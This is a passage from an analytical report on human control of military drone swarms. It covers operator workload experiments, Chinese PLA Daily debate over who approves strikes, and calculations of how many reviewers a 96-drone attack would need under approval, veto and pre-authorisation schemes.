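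The commander also had help from other team members, who changed batteries, watched for accidents and ran the software that passed on the orders. One of them told the commander which plans and tactics to carry out, so the commander did not make all the decisions. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), an account of another swarm in the same programme, describes five roles: a commander, an operator, a "swarm health engineer", a field operations officer and field support staff. The commander followed the situation while the operator directed the robots. When a single robot needed attention, the operator could pass it to the health engineer. This division of labour protects the operator from the kind of work that overloaded the commanders at Fort Campbell, but it adds a person to the crew.

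### When a swarm shrinks

A swarm loses drones in combat, which might make the operator's job easier. Hunt and colleagues tested this in 2026 with 34 people recruited online. The participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the participants had to name its colour and rate their mental workload from 1 to 7.

After small reductions in the size of the swarm, people tended to rate their workload as high as or higher than when the size had stayed the same, apparently because they were still occupied with the larger swarm. After small increases, the ratings were equal or lower. This pattern disappeared with larger changes, and Hunt and colleagues suggest that the surprise resets people's attention. Sudden large increases made the answers less accurate, while large reductions improved them slightly.

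The effects were modest, and a swarm operator wouldn't stare at dots to see which one disappears. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could report a lost drone, and they expect operators to spend more of their time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems. Still, the result is relevant to Atlas, whose reserve drones replace those the enemy destroys. If a first wave shrinks from 24 drones to 22, the operator may not find the work any easier, and if 16 reserves then join at once, the operator may follow the larger swarm less well for a while.

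### Judging targets under attack

These experiments measure workload, searching and navigation. They offer very little evidence about how well one person could judge targets for a large swarm, especially while an enemy is shooting at the drones, jamming them and trying to deceive them.

At Fort Campbell, printed tags represented everything the robots had to find, including enemies, bombs and civilians. A robot's camera read the number on a tag, and the software looked it up in a table and put the matching symbol on the commander's display. Simulated enemies could disable robots over a short-range radio link, but the robots never had to tell a civilian from a soldier by appearance. Adams and colleagues warn that a system that has to recognize real objects would make more mistakes or have to show how confident it was, and that either could increase the commander's workload.

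The commander did not check the robots' findings on live video either. The team had tried video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors because the pictures were poor, bandwidth was limited and robots kept losing contact. Inside buildings there was no connection. Adams and colleagues think a commander could reasonably use a limited number of video feeds, but they expect even a few to add to the workload. The strongest evidence that one person can supervise about 100 robots therefore comes from an exercise in which the commander did not watch live video.

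*Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes one team's entry in another DARPA competition, held underground. The team had designed its robots to need very little human help, but at the first event, in a tunnel, the human supervisor noticed that they sometimes reported the wrong type of object or the wrong location. The team had planned a rigid process for passing on the robots' reports, and the experience convinced it that some situations called for quick human intervention. Checking reports took attention, and the supervisor's workload then rose substantially as the fleet grew, until improvements to the interface reduced it.

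Some simulations resemble combat more closely. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes one in which a single operator directs aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles against several enemies at once while protecting something of value. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, four drones attacked air defences, and in some cases the operator had to arm and fire the weapons manually. The software unlocked the firing button only when the drone was armed and at the correct target. Operators could act late or forget a drone, but they did not have to work out what the target was, because the mission plan specified it.

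## Who do Chinese writers say should decide to strike?

When a mission plan specifies the targets, someone has made the main decision before the drones arrive. Chinese writers on swarms rarely make clear who should make that decision. They widely agree that a human commander should be in charge of an operation, but they differ on whether a person must approve the strikes within it, and many don't address the question.

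Most of the relevant articles appeared in *PLA Daily*. Lim (2026) notes in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that the newspaper is the official paper of the Central Military Commission, the Party body that commands the armed forces, and that it prints nothing without institutional authorization. A signed article is therefore an opinion the PLA was willing to print, and some of these opinions are hard to reconcile.

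A person can approve very different things before a strike:

| What a person approves | Example | What the drones still decide |
|---|---|---|
| One target | The radar beside the quarry | Which drone attacks, and from where |
| A group of targets | The six radars on a list | The order of the attacks as well |
| An area | Any radar in this valley before noon | Which objects are radars, and how many to attack |
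| A mission | Open a safe route for tonight's aircraft | What kinds of object to attack |
| The launch | Release the drones | Whatever their loaded instructions leave open |

Someone who draws up a list of six radars may have examined each one, though perhaps hours before the attack, but someone who approves an area for attack can't have examined the targets, because nobody knows yet what the drones will find there.

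### A person must step in before the strike

Chen and Stewart find that most Chinese operating concepts fall between remote control and full autonomy. The drones can strike only if a person intervenes, but they handle the rest of the mission themselves. This requirement is stricter than command by intervention in general.

Their finding is the best evidence that Chinese writers generally want a person involved in the use of force. It doesn't show whether they want that person to review each target or authorize a group at once, since an officer who accepts a list of twenty vehicles with a single tap has also intervened.

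In their July 2026 article on foreign drones, Tu, Song and Yang write that the most autonomous kind of drone they describe would attack 无需等待后方指令 ("without waiting for orders from the rear"). Yet they conclude that algorithms cannot replace people in making the 最终决断 ("final decision"). These statements are compatible if the final decision is to send the drone out with permission to attack what it finds, but they contradict each other if it is to approve the attack itself.

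Tu and his co-authors put the machine's 开火权 ("authority to fire") in quotation marks and ask whether clear and reliable rules exist for handing key parts of an attack to algorithms, but they don't propose any. They also describe arms control talks on autonomous weapons as a contest for the moral high ground. China supports human control in principle at the United Nations, so an official newspaper has a diplomatic reason to end cautiously.

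Lim measured how often *PLA Daily* articles assert human authority, using keyword searches of more than 145,000 articles from January 2018 to June 2026. The number of articles asserting a commander's final authority over operations that use AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, while the number mentioning AI or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513. The share of these articles asserting a commander's authority therefore grew only from about 5 to 6 percent, so most of the increase reflects the newspaper's growing coverage of AI and unmanned systems.

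Lim counted phrases including "the commander decides", "humans bear final responsibility" and "human-in-the-loop". A commander can decide on a plan for a whole campaign, and can bear responsibility for a strike without having known about it. Lim cautions that the method shows how often the paper frames an issue in certain ways and can't replace a close reading of each article. The counts are strong evidence that the PLA is publicly committed to human command, but they can't show how many writers want a person to approve each target.

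Lim also writes that the paper usually describes commanders as delegating limited autonomy and keeping the authority to intervene. This is weaker human control than Chen and Stewart describe, because an officer who may stop an attack doesn't have to approve it first.

### The drones act on the commander's intent

Other writers expect swarms to carry out a commander's intent with little or no further approval. On October 29, 2026, *PLA Daily* published an article by Wang Jun and Yan Zhensheng on "unmanned precision strike operations" (无人精确毁伤作战). Unmanned platforms would locate targets, attack them and assess the damage. The targets would include command centres, air-defence sites and the enemy's "war potential" (战争潜力).

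Wang and Yan want to 降低后方指令依赖 ("reduce reliance on orders from the rear") and strengthen the swarm's ability to judge, allocate and attack on its own (自主研判、分配、突击). They do not mention any step where a person approves a target.

This wording still leaves room for human decisions. Reducing reliance on orders doesn't mean abolishing them, and "allocate" could mean dividing up targets that a person has already chosen. Wang and Yan also want the whole process, from locating a target to assessing the damage, to be 弹性可控 ("flexibly controllable"). They don't specify who would control it or whether control would include calling off an attack. The phrase could describe a stop button, or software that adjusts the number of drones sent to each target.

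Chinese writers say that when the enemy destroys some drones or cuts some links, the network should fill the gaps, reorganize itself and keep up frequent attacks on the enemy's vital points. A person could go on approving targets if the new connections still reach one. Otherwise, the drones have to rely on an approval given before the break. That approval could cover a list of fixed sites, but for moving targets it would have to cover an area or a type of target.

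The phrase "war potential" makes the missing approval step more serious. A military radar emits a recognizable signal and has a military purpose, but war potential might include a fuel depot, a factory or a power station. Whether attacking one is lawful depends on what it supplies and who would suffer. Planners could decide this for a particular factory before a war, because factories don't move. Leaving the decision to a drone that recognizes factories would be much harder to justify. Wang and Yan don't propose this, but they don't rule it out.

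*管窥智能化作战管理内在机理* (Zhang Long, Zhu Lianhong and Chen Xin, *PLA Daily*, December 2026) describes more fully how a commander's intent might reach the drones. The commander expresses a general intent, and planning software turns it into a list of smaller tasks and adds firm limits, for example on where units may move. The system then announces the targets to all units. Each unit calculates what it would use up or lose in an attack and how likely it is to survive, and the most suitable one "claims" (认领) the target. If the enemy destroys that unit, another takes over.

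Under this system, they write, battle management 不再硬性规定谁打哪个目标 ("no longer rigidly dictates who hits which target"). People may still choose the targets even if they don't choose which drone attacks each one. If an officer checks ten vehicles and puts them on the target list, and thirty drones then compete for them, a person has reviewed all ten targets. But if software adds a vehicle whenever a sensor reading matches a stored description, perhaps nobody has reviewed any. Zhang and his co-authors do not explain who or what puts targets on the list.

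Their system also needs a common "yardstick of value" and "cost threshold" (价值标尺与代价阈值). In a simple version, a missile launcher might be worth 10 points and a lorry 2, and a drone might attack anything worth more than its own 3 points. The swarm would attack launchers and ignore lorries. If the value of a lorry were raised to 4, the swarm could attack every lorry within reach. Whoever sets that number makes a targeting decision with far wider effects than approving any single strike.

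Planners would also load the rules of engagement (交战准则) and the features of targets into every unit before the fighting, so that units that can't communicate would still reach similar judgments. In effect, this is a group authorization written into software. Zhang and his co-authors see the similarity as a strength, and it does help coordination, but it makes checking targets less reliable. If one drone mistakes an ambulance for a launcher, a second drone with the same software and a similar view will probably make the same mistake, so its agreement does little to confirm the target.

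Once the operation is under way, units may change their methods within set boundaries. If a disruption threatens the whole task, the system readjusts the other units involved. Zhang and his co-authors don't mention asking a person at that point. The commander's clearest role is to set the intent at the beginning. In the table above, this is closest to approving a mission.

Engineers at the manufacturer CETC make the boldest claim. In a 2026 state television video, they describe their drones as free of human control and say that "even with zero signal" the drones can complete the mission together, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute.

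With no signal, nobody can approve a target or cancel an attack. If the mission includes a strike, any approval must come before the signal is lost, and the decision to launch might be the only approval. But the engineers could have been talking about searching or flying in formation, which drones can do alone without raising the question of who authorizes force. They were also describing what their product can do. Even if it can attack without a signal, the PLA decides whether a unit may use it that way.

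### People keep the strategy

A third group of writers assigns the large questions to people but does not discuss individual strikes. In a *PLA Daily* article of November 24, 2026, Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng propose a division of labour they call 人脑定性、机器定量 (roughly, human brains make the qualitative judgments and machines do the quantitative work). Algorithms would sort the data and generate a picture of the battlefield, freeing people to make strategic judgments, weigh values and think creatively.

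Zhang and Meng also write that drones, soldiers, reconnaissance platforms and command centres should all be able to act as thinking "nodes" that needn't wait passively for orders (不用被动等待执行指令). These nodes would observe, consider threats, judge the situation and share their conclusions without waiting. Attacking is not among the tasks listed, though the phrase about orders could be read out of context as permission to fire. If the enemy knocks out a command post, the remaining nodes are supposed to keep a basic cycle of understanding going, but Zhang and Meng do not extend this to strikes.

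"Weighing values" (价值权衡) could include deciding whether a target is important enough to justify the danger to nearby civilians, which would require people to look at some individual strikes. It could equally mean balancing the aims of a campaign. Zhang and Meng's own example of a decision is on this larger scale. They want software to list the possible plans and estimate the odds and costs of each, so that commanders can choose one that is good enough in the time available. The commander would then be approving a plan, which may contain many engagements.

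The *PLA Daily* article on victory through quantity, which McCauley analysed, has a similar gap. It reserves strategic judgment and planning for people but does not specify who approves a strike. People who write about strategy may simply regard strike approval as a matter for regulations. Even so, a statement that people play the decisive role in war is poor evidence of support for human review of each strike.

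### Permission level by level

*PLA Daily* has published a debate about how much human officers may decide for themselves. Between July 30 and late November 2026, it ran at least four articles in favour of giving frontline commanders more freedom, according to DroneXL, which drew on the *South China Morning Post*. The first called mission command the "basic mode of distributed operations". Under mission command, a superior sets the objective and a subordinate chooses how to reach it.

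On October 18, Shi Jiading and Zhao Lin wrote that forces in recent conflicts had missed opportunities because they had to seek approval "level by level" before striking. If a request passes through three headquarters and each takes two minutes, the answer comes after six minutes, by which time a missile launcher driving at 40 kilometres per hour has moved four kilometres.

Shi and Zhao propose automatically widening a frontline unit's authority when a sudden threat appears and narrowing it again when the situation settles. Their article, *善于向“柔性指挥”要战斗力*, calls for "dynamic authorization" (动态授权), but only provided that command stays centralized and unified (集中统一指挥). They would keep strategic and campaign-level operations under central control.

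Widening authority "automatically" in response to a sudden threat would be much more of a problem for a swarm than for an infantry company. Someone has to define a sudden threat in advance, and an enemy who learned the definition could trigger the change on purpose, for example by sending a few decoys. A company commander with wider authority can still look at the decoys and hold fire, but in a swarm the same change might switch a setting from "wait for approval" to "attack". Shi and Zhao were writing about units with officers in them, so applying their idea to drones is an extrapolation.

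Xu Changshuai and Feng Xiaoyu of the Air Force Research Institute came closest to defining what a superior would approve. In an article of November 2, they described how Ukrainian units use the Delta software and wrote that time has become "a scarcer tactical resource than firepower". According to their description, troops can hit a target without asking again if it lies inside their assigned area and they received the authority beforehand.

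This is approval of an area, so whether a person reviews each strike depends on who receives the authority. If a brigade gives it to a team with one first-person-view drone, the pilot still sees each vehicle before hitting it. If the brigade gives it to an operator with 96 drones that find their own targets, nobody may review the individual strikes. Xu and Feng's article describes Ukrainian practice and ran on the paper's page about foreign militaries, so it isn't a rule for Chinese units.

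Support for more delegation predates the series. On June 21, Zhu Yelei and Cai Chao wrote in *PLA Daily* that commanders should keep precise control of key points and key forces but 防止过度干预 ("prevent excessive intervention"), which stifles subordinates' initiative. They say that how closely a commander should manage depends on the task, the conditions and the subordinates' abilities, and they warn against waiting for complete information before acting. The subordinates whose "initiative and creativity" they want to protect include officers, and their argument does not depend on machines having either quality, though a reader could use it to argue for leaving strikes to a capable swarm.

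The PLA practises some delegation. In an exercise described in Chinascope's *PLA Trains Lower-Echelon Commanders in Joint-Operations Leadership*, a battalion-level commander directed several combat elements in coordinated strikes. It's unclear whether he or she chose the targets or received them from the brigade. The brigade's leaders said such training had become routine, though recent exercises had exposed poor fire-control decisions. Superiors could respond to such mistakes with more training, or by making the decisions themselves.

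The PLA's structure gives some support to the American analysts who doubt that the Party will let officers decide for themselves. According to DroneXL, a Party committee oversees major decisions within a unit, and the commander shares responsibility with a political commissar, an officer who represents the Party. These arrangements don't show what the Party would allow a machine to do.

### What Party control might mean for machines

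One could infer that tight political control will preserve human approval, because a leadership that makes its officers get permission before they strike seems unlikely to let software strike without it. The journalist Stephen Chen reported in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* (2024) that China forbids AI to lead the armed forces. Scientists at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College had built a "virtual commander" to lead simulated wars, but they confined it to a laboratory.

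The ban is consistent with this inference but is weak evidence about strikes. An AI that commanded an army would compete with the Party for power, but a drone that attacks a radar on a list would not, even if nobody checked the target first. China could keep every AI commander in the laboratory and still send out thousands of drones that choose their own targets within a human commander's plan.

One could also infer the opposite, that political control favours machines that follow preset orders. A leader who distrusts junior officers may prefer software because it does not hesitate, defect or reinterpret an order. A central staff could approve one set of rules and copy it into every drone. The preloaded rules that Zhang Long and his co-authors describe would suit such a leader.

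There is clear evidence of distrust. Lim writes that the purge of January 2026 left the Central Military Commission with only two members instead of its usual seven. Lim also cites Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, who studied thousands of Chinese military procurement requests and think the leadership may turn to AI to make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps.

Lim adds that purges encourage officers to report what their leaders want to hear, which would corrupt any AI that relies on such reports. Targeting software that learns mainly from sensor data would be affected much less. Leaders might therefore come to trust drone footage more than officers' reports.

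But the procurement argument is about software that helps commanders decide, and a staff can use such software while a person approves every target. Lim found almost no support in *PLA Daily* for letting AI replace commanders. A leader who cares about control also may not want weapons that nobody can recall. A swarm over the Taiwan Strait could mistake an American ship for a Taiwanese one and widen the war before anyone in Beijing knew.

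The two inferences can both hold, because strict central control can preserve a human decision about each target while removing the final human check before the attack. Suppose a theatre headquarters examines 40 fixed sites on Monday, its Party committee agrees to the list, and drones attack all 40 on Wednesday. People have chosen every site, no junior officer can add or remove one, and the Party has had as much control as it could want. But if families move into one of the buildings on Tuesday to take shelter, nobody is in a position to notice.

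This works less well for targets that move. A headquarters can't list the position of a mobile launcher two days ahead, so it must either trust someone nearer the front to decide or approve a description of the target for the drones to match. The debate in *PLA Daily* is about trusting officers. A leadership that refused to trust them, but still wanted to hit mobile launchers quickly, would have a strong reason to rely on the drones.

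What a drone is set to do when it loses its link would be the best test of the two inferences. A drone that circles or flies home keeps the requirement for human approval but loses some effectiveness, while one that continues the attack relies on orders set in advance. The CETC engineers' claim about "zero signal" is only weak evidence that the drones would continue.

### Responsibility without review

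Lim finds that *PLA Daily* defends human command mainly on professional grounds. Operational arguments outnumber those about Party control by more than 20 to one, although Lim warns that professional language can also serve political purposes. *PLA Daily* argues that only a human commander can bear the risks and responsibility of war, because nobody can hold an algorithm to account.

That argument would hold even if the commander never saw a target. If a brigade commander orders an attack and a swarm carries out 20 engagements in the next 20 minutes, the commander is responsible for all 20 but may have reviewed none. If one of them hits a bus full of civilians, that responsibility determines who has to answer for it afterwards, but reviewing the target beforehand might have prevented it.

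An officer who expects to be punished for a mistake has good reason to ask for the picture before a strike, so fear of blame can lead to more review. It can also lead to less, because an officer might prefer to launch drones under rules that a higher headquarters approved, so that an error would look like the headquarters' fault. Either reaction would be understandable after years of purges.

The commander and the swarm's operator will often be different people. When these writers discuss human judgment, they nearly always mean the commander's (指挥员). Tu, Song and Yang mention the operator (操作员) mainly as the person who has to steer older drones from the rear. Giving the commander the final decision therefore doesn't establish what the operator has to do. The commander may have approved a mission, and the operator may have orders to approve each target, to watch for mistakes, or only to launch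 the drones.

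## Could one operator review every strike?

An operator ordered to approve each target needs enough time to review it. Published accounts of Atlas don't give review times or the rate at which the drones find targets, so the time budget below combines CCTV's figures with assumptions.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Drones | 96, from two launchers holding 48 each | CCTV+ |
| Launch interval | 3 seconds at each launcher | CCTV+ |
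| Targets | 96, one for each drone | Assumption |
| Review time | 30 seconds per target | Assumption |
| Strike window | 10 minutes | Assumption |
| Reviewer | One person with no other work and no pauses | Assumption |

The strike window is the time in which an attack is still useful, before the targets move away or the drones run low on power.

Two launchers together put all 96 drones in the air in 141 seconds. A reviewer who started at the first launch and spent 30 seconds on each target would finish only four in that time. Reviewing all 96 targets would take one person 48 minutes. In the ten-minute window, one person could review 20 of the 96, so a full review would need five people.

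Five people is optimistic, because it leaves no time for rest, radio calls or a second look. Operators in several studies did worse when their workload exceeded 70 percent. If reviewers stayed within that limit, each could review 14 targets in the window, and 96 targets would need seven people.

### How long does a review take?

Thirty seconds could be too long or too short. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave people seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. That may be enough time to match a picture to a guide, but it leaves no time to check who else is near the target.

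The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) repeats reports that Israeli operators in the Gaza war spent about 20 seconds reviewing each person whom Lavender, an AI system, had marked as a target. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong.

American plans imply a longer review. According to C4ISRNET, the goal for Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting software, was to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the army corps that tested it had roughly 20 people in its targeting cell. If they shared the work equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. But the hourly figure was a goal, and many tactical decisions are not strikes.

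Some targets take far longer to review. In the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, the same corps describes being able to review a sensitive target within two hours as an achievement. Much of that time is probably spent waiting for other people, but no part of such a process fits into 30 seconds.

| Review time | Reviews in ten minutes | Share of 96 targets | People needed for all 96 |
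|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 60 | 63 percent | 2 |
| 20 seconds | 30 | 31 percent | 4 |
| 30 seconds | 20 | 21 percent | 5 |
| 72 seconds | 8 | 8 percent | 12 |
| 5 minutes | 2 | 2 percent | 48 |

Even at ten seconds per target, one person can't review them all.

Targeting can get faster without reviews getting shorter. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, told an interviewer that people used to spend about 3 percent of their time analysing data and 97 percent collecting it. By that estimate, an hour of work included less than two minutes of analysis, and software could do all the collecting without reducing that time. Commanders could also use the time saved to attack more targets.

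CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes American admiral Brad Cooper's March 2026 promise that people "will always make final decisions" on what to shoot, while AI turns hours of work into seconds. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a hearing in Washington that September were less confident. A person could make every final decision and still have too little time to check any of them.

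### Targets per minute

The number of reviewers that an attack needs is:

reviewers = targets × review time / strike window

This formula does not include the number of drones, which matters only when more drones mean more targets. The next table varies the time budget's assumptions one at a time.

| Change | Work for the reviewers | Total time | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 reviews | 48 minutes | 5 |
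| The 96 drones share three targets | 3 reviews | 90 seconds | 1 |
| Only 40 drones carry warheads | 40 reviews | 20 minutes | 2 |
| Staff approve 76 of the targets before launch | 20 reviews in flight | 10 minutes | 1 |
| The drones loiter, doubling the window to 20 minutes | 96 reviews | 48 minutes | 3 |
| The drones attack in six waves of 16, ten minutes apart | 16 reviews per wave | 48 minutes | 1 |
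| Each approval covers eight strikes | 12 approvals | 6 minutes | 1 |

With three shared targets, the operator could spend more than three minutes on each and still finish within the window. In the last row, each of the 12 approvals covers a group of strikes, so none is an individual review, even though the workload looks manageable. If an approval takes 30 seconds and covers eight strikes, the operator has less than four seconds to review each one.

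Loitering and attacking in waves would both give the operator more time, but both have military drawbacks. Wang Yunfei, a Chinese military expert quoted by EurAsian Times, says that drones can loiter over a target and watch it before striking. For one person to review all 96 targets, though, the last drone would have to circle for more than 47 minutes, possibly under fire. Wang also expects attacks in several waves to overwhelm air defences, but waves ten minutes apart could instead give the defenders time to reload.

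One person may therefore be able to review every strike by a large swarm but not by a small one. At 30 seconds per target, one person can review an attack by 200 drones on four bridges in two minutes. If 12 drones find 12 different vehicles within two minutes, one person would need six minutes to review them, so the unit needs three reviewers to keep up.

The air campaign against Iran in 2026 was slower than either example. CSIS reports that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about 0.7 a minute. Ninety-six targets in ten minutes is 9.6 a minute, almost 14 times that rate. At 30 seconds each, one person could in principle have looked at 1,000 targets in a little over eight hours.

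Reviews are also delayed when targets appear in bunches, which an average rate doesn't show. Suppose that targets appear at random, at an average of 1.6 a minute, which keeps one reviewer busy 80 percent of the time. According to queueing theory, a target then waits an average of one minute for its review to begin, and a lorry at 40 kilometres per hour travels about 670 metres in that time. At one target a minute, the average wait falls to 15 seconds. A unit that wants prompt reviews has to leave its reviewers idle part of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the wish for fewer operators.

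### Four kinds of approval

In the original budget, the reviewer doesn't reach 76 of the 96 targets. The kind of approval the drones need determines what they do about those 76. The table describes a simple version of each kind, which designers could modify.

| | Approval before each strike | Veto with a time limit | Group authorization | Approval at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | A picture of one target | A target and a countdown | A list, a formation or an area | The plan and the target data |
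| If the person does nothing | The drone holds its fire | The drone attacks | Before approval, nothing happens; afterwards, the drones attack | Before launch, nothing happens; afterwards, the drones attack |
| If the target moves | The drone follows it or asks again | The drone follows it while the countdown runs | The drones follow it within the limits of the approval | A drone with fixed coordinates hits the old position; one that searches may find the target or something similar |
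| If civilians appear | The person can refuse, or cancel until shortly before impact | The person must notice and object in time | The attack continues unless someone is watching and can stop it | The attack continues unless the drones still accept orders |
| If the link fails | Drones without approval hold their fire | The drone attacks, unless the failure stops the countdown | The drones continue within the approval | The drones continue |

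Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) place the first two arrangements at levels three and four of a five-level scale they adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At level three, a program selects targets and a person must approve each attack beforehand. At level four, the program selects and attacks targets, and the person can only override the program or abort the attack.

The difference between requiring approval and allowing a veto is large when there are more targets than one person can review. Suppose 10 percent of the 96 targets are mistakes, the error rate the Lieber Institute cites for Lavender, and the reviewer checks 20 targets at random and catches every mistake among them. If each strike needs approval, the drones carry out 18 correct strikes and no mistaken ones. If strikes go ahead unless vetoed, the drones carry out about 86 correct strikes and eight mistaken ones, because the reviewer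 has stopped only two of almost ten mistakes.

In this example, requiring approval prevents eight mistaken strikes but also 68 correct ones. A commander who needs those 68 will be tempted to use the veto instead. Adding four reviewers would avoid this choice but would give up the advertised operator-to-drone ratio.

A veto works as a review only if the operator can get through the queue before the countdown ends. If the drones find 96 targets at once and each has a two-minute countdown, the operator can look at only four before all the countdowns end. A sudden rush of targets may also unsettle people. A participant in the swarm-size experiment by Hunt and colleagues said that a jump from few drones to many "increased my stress and decreased performance".

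American policy treats a weapon as autonomous even if an operator can veto its strikes, because it can select and attack targets without further input. Under the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Weapons with an operator veto are exempt when they defend a base, ship or vehicle by attacking equipment, such as incoming missiles. Such targets are unlikely to be civilian, and waiting for approval could be fatal. An attacking swarm like Atlas would not be exempt.

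Under the same directive, an operator can select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a model of tank does not count as such a group. By this standard, an operator who approves six known radars has selected the targets, but one who approves "any radar in this valley" has left the selection to the weapon.

When an operator approves strikes at launch, the review depends entirely on the planning. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* describes how one operator can use a mission-planning app to direct tens of fixed-wing drones in a long-range strike. The ratio is high, but the operator may have had hours to study each target before take-off.

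### When the link fails

Reviewing a target requires much more bandwidth than steering a swarm, because an image clear enough to tell a generator from a radar contains far more data than an order to search a wood. RUSI notes that links carrying high-definition video can suddenly degrade after a few kilometres, although newer equipment reaches ten kilometres or more. An operator might therefore still be able to order an attack after losing the ability to check the target.

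Short video interruptions reduce the number of targets one person can review, from 20 to 12 if the video works for only six minutes out of ten. A delayed picture is more dangerous than a missing one, because the operator may not realize it is old. Someone walking at normal speed covers about 40 metres in 30 seconds, far enough to enter the blast area after an operator has seen an empty road.

A failed link is especially dangerous under a veto, because the lack of an objection could mean either that the operator agrees or that contact has been lost. Designers could solve this by having the operator's station send a regular signal and stopping the countdown if the signal is lost. The drone would then need approval or a restored link before it attacked. But this gives the enemy a reason to jam the link, since jamming would stop the attack.

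The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive explicitly barred a drone with semi-autonomous weapons that had lost contact from attacking any target that an authorized operator had not already selected. A person still had to choose the target, but the strike could go ahead without a final review. The current directive, issued in 2023, requires a weapon that can't finish an attack within the intended time and area to stop or get further input. A drone without a link in that situation would have to stop, because it couldn't get that input.

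Some weapons already strike without approval at the end of their flight. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* cites reports that Ukraine's army uses loitering munitions in this way. If a person approved the target a minute earlier, the drone is only completing an approved attack. But if the drone can switch to another target after losing contact, the earlier approval no longer covers what it hits. CETC claims that its drones can complete a mission without any signal, but this claim doesn't specify whether they would attack only an approved target or could switch to another.

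### Is a quick click a review?

Even with a good link and a short queue, an operator might approve targets without really checking them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. People may follow wrong advice or overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. The report adds that the effect's size seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

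Governments and campaigners who disagree about new rules for autonomous weapons agree that an operator must do more than click a button. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a United States paper for United Nations talks, says that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" exercises little judgment, if any. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, likewise rejected pressing a "fire" button on a computer's cue "without cognitive clarity or awareness".

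Kahn and colleagues tested how future officers respond to such cues. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, each classified ten aircraft. They gave an answer, usually received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, which was sometimes wrong, and could then change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022.

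In the easier trials, people had enough information to find the right answer themselves. When the AI system gave wrong advice in these trials, the cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the public. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 percent right in practice rounds without time pressure, while the public got 52 percent, hardly better than guessing. The public therefore had more reason to take advice, but the difference in switching remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores.

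Both groups in the experiment "rejected" correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, but this figure probably overstates their distrust of AI because it seems to include cases in which a cadet already had the right answer and kept it. With 236 cadets, five easier trials each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, one would expect about 524 trials with AI advice. The analysis covers 516, which suggests that those cases were not removed.

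These results are fairly encouraging for human review, because they suggest that trained people can resist bad advice even when they have only seconds to look. But the cadets gave an answer before they saw the advice, while an operator who sees a box marked "radar" around a vehicle gets the advice first. The cadets also judged only ten aircraft, far fewer than 96, and were not under fire. The experiment couldn't measure failures to act when the system gives no warning, and those failures would make a veto useless.

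More accurate software might make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, in which people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If the software is right about the first 95 targets, the operator may be poorly prepared to question the last. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing automation wears down the skills oversight requires. An operator who spends months approving correct targets gets little practice at spotting mistakes.

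It is less clear that haste itself increases automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI advice to pathologists, cites some studies in which people relied more on automation under time pressure and others in which they relied less. A hurried operator who distrusts the software might instead reject good targets. Human judgment isn't always safer, either. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after dismissing their system's correct identification of it as civilian.

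Volume is a more definite danger, because approving items one at a time turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Its suggested remedies include having reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the recommendation, asking them to give reasons whether they agree or disagree, and checking a sample of their approvals. These measures take time. If they doubled the review to 60 seconds, one person could review ten targets in the window, and reviewing all 96 would take ten people.

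The operator's organization matters too. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) concludes that meaningful control depends on what operators can see, how the system presents uncertainty, whether they can challenge its choices, and how their organization judges their decisions. An operator whose superiors complain about every delay will soon learn to rush reviews, even on a well-designed screen.

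Some parts of a review cannot be shortened, such as weighing the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, which the laws of war require of an attacker. HCSS (2025), a Dutch research institute, warns that AI tools may reduce this judgment to a calculation. If the screen shows "expected civilian deaths: 2, limit: 5", the operator can compare the numbers in a second without considering whether the target is worth two lives. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) calls on states to ensure that decisions about life and death do not become automated in practice.

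Exercises with planted errors could also show whether operators actually review the targets they approve. If 5 of 96 proposed targets were buses and an operator approved all five, that operator would not be reviewing them, even after spending a minute on each. An operator who caught all five in ten seconds each would deserve more confidence. Researchers would have to plant errors rarely, because an operator who expected several in every session would be more alert than in combat.

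### Approving fixed targets in advance

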